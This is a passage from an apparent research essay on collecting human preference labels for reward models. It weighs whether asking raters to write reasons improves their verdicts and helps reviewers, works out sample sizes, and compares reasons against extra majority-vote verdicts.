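If raters without reasons judge 60% of conflict pairs correctly, a study would need about 350 independent verdicts per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. But one rater's verdicts aren't independent, because someone who favours long answers will do so repeatedly. If each rater judges 20 conflict pairs, and the correlation between a rater's verdicts is a modest 0.1, each group would need about 50 people.

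Some raters may have an AI model write their reasons. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) required its participants to write reasons and excluded anyone whose text appeared to come from a generative model. Excluding raters this way here would bias the result, because it would remove dishonest raters from the two groups that write reasons but leave them in the group that doesn't. Researchers could instead screen everyone with a short writing task before assigning them to groups.

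The researchers would next train a scalar reward model on each group's verdicts, using the same starting model and number of labels, and repeat the training several times. They would then test these models on new conflict pairs with different flaws. Any reliable difference between the models would have to come from the verdicts.

Researchers could test whether the reasons themselves are useful by adding the earlier comparison between reviewers who see the reasons and reviewers who see only the verdicts, giving both groups equal time. They would then train more reward models on both sets of corrected labels.

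The case for recording reasons would be weak if writing them didn't improve verdicts and reading them didn't help reviewers find more flaws. Showing this would take an experiment large enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. If only the verdicts improved, developers could ask for reasons without paying anyone to read them. Reasons would still be worth collecting for review if they helped only the reviewers.

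Raters who write their reasons first might even choose the flawed response more often because its advantages are easier to describe, much as students who analysed their reasons made poorer choices among jams. If that happens, developers should ask for reasons only after the verdict, or not at all.

### Reasons or more verdicts

Even if reasons help, developers might do more good by spending the same money on extra verdicts. By the earlier estimate, typing a short reason adds 6% to 31% to a rater's reading time. Five verdicts with reasons would therefore cost about as much as five or six without them, plus the cost of any review.

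Extra verdicts usually help, but less than they would if raters made independent mistakes. In the first round of the study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. Many raters evidently misjudged the same sentences, because a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time if their mistakes had been independent.

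How much extra verdicts help with a subtle flaw depends on what raters do when they miss it. Suppose each rater has a 27% chance of noticing the flaw, the rate for unassisted people in the study by Saunders and colleagues. The raters who miss it might guess, or they might all prefer the flawed response because it is longer.

| Raters who miss the flaw | One rater is right | Majority of five is right |
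|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 64% | 74% |
| Prefer the flawed response | 27% | 13% |

In the second case, collecting more verdicts makes the label worse. But there is a 79% chance that at least one of the five raters noticed the flaw. If that rater wrote it down, a reviewer could check it and overrule the majority.

A developer could also send every pair with a split vote to a reviewer, without collecting any reasons. But raters often disagree because of ordinary differences, such as taste, and the reviewer can't tell from a split vote what to check. Recorded reasons would save the most time when the reviewer can test them quickly, for example by running the code or opening the citation. Even then, some of the reported flaws would be false alarms, and the reviewer would have to check those too.
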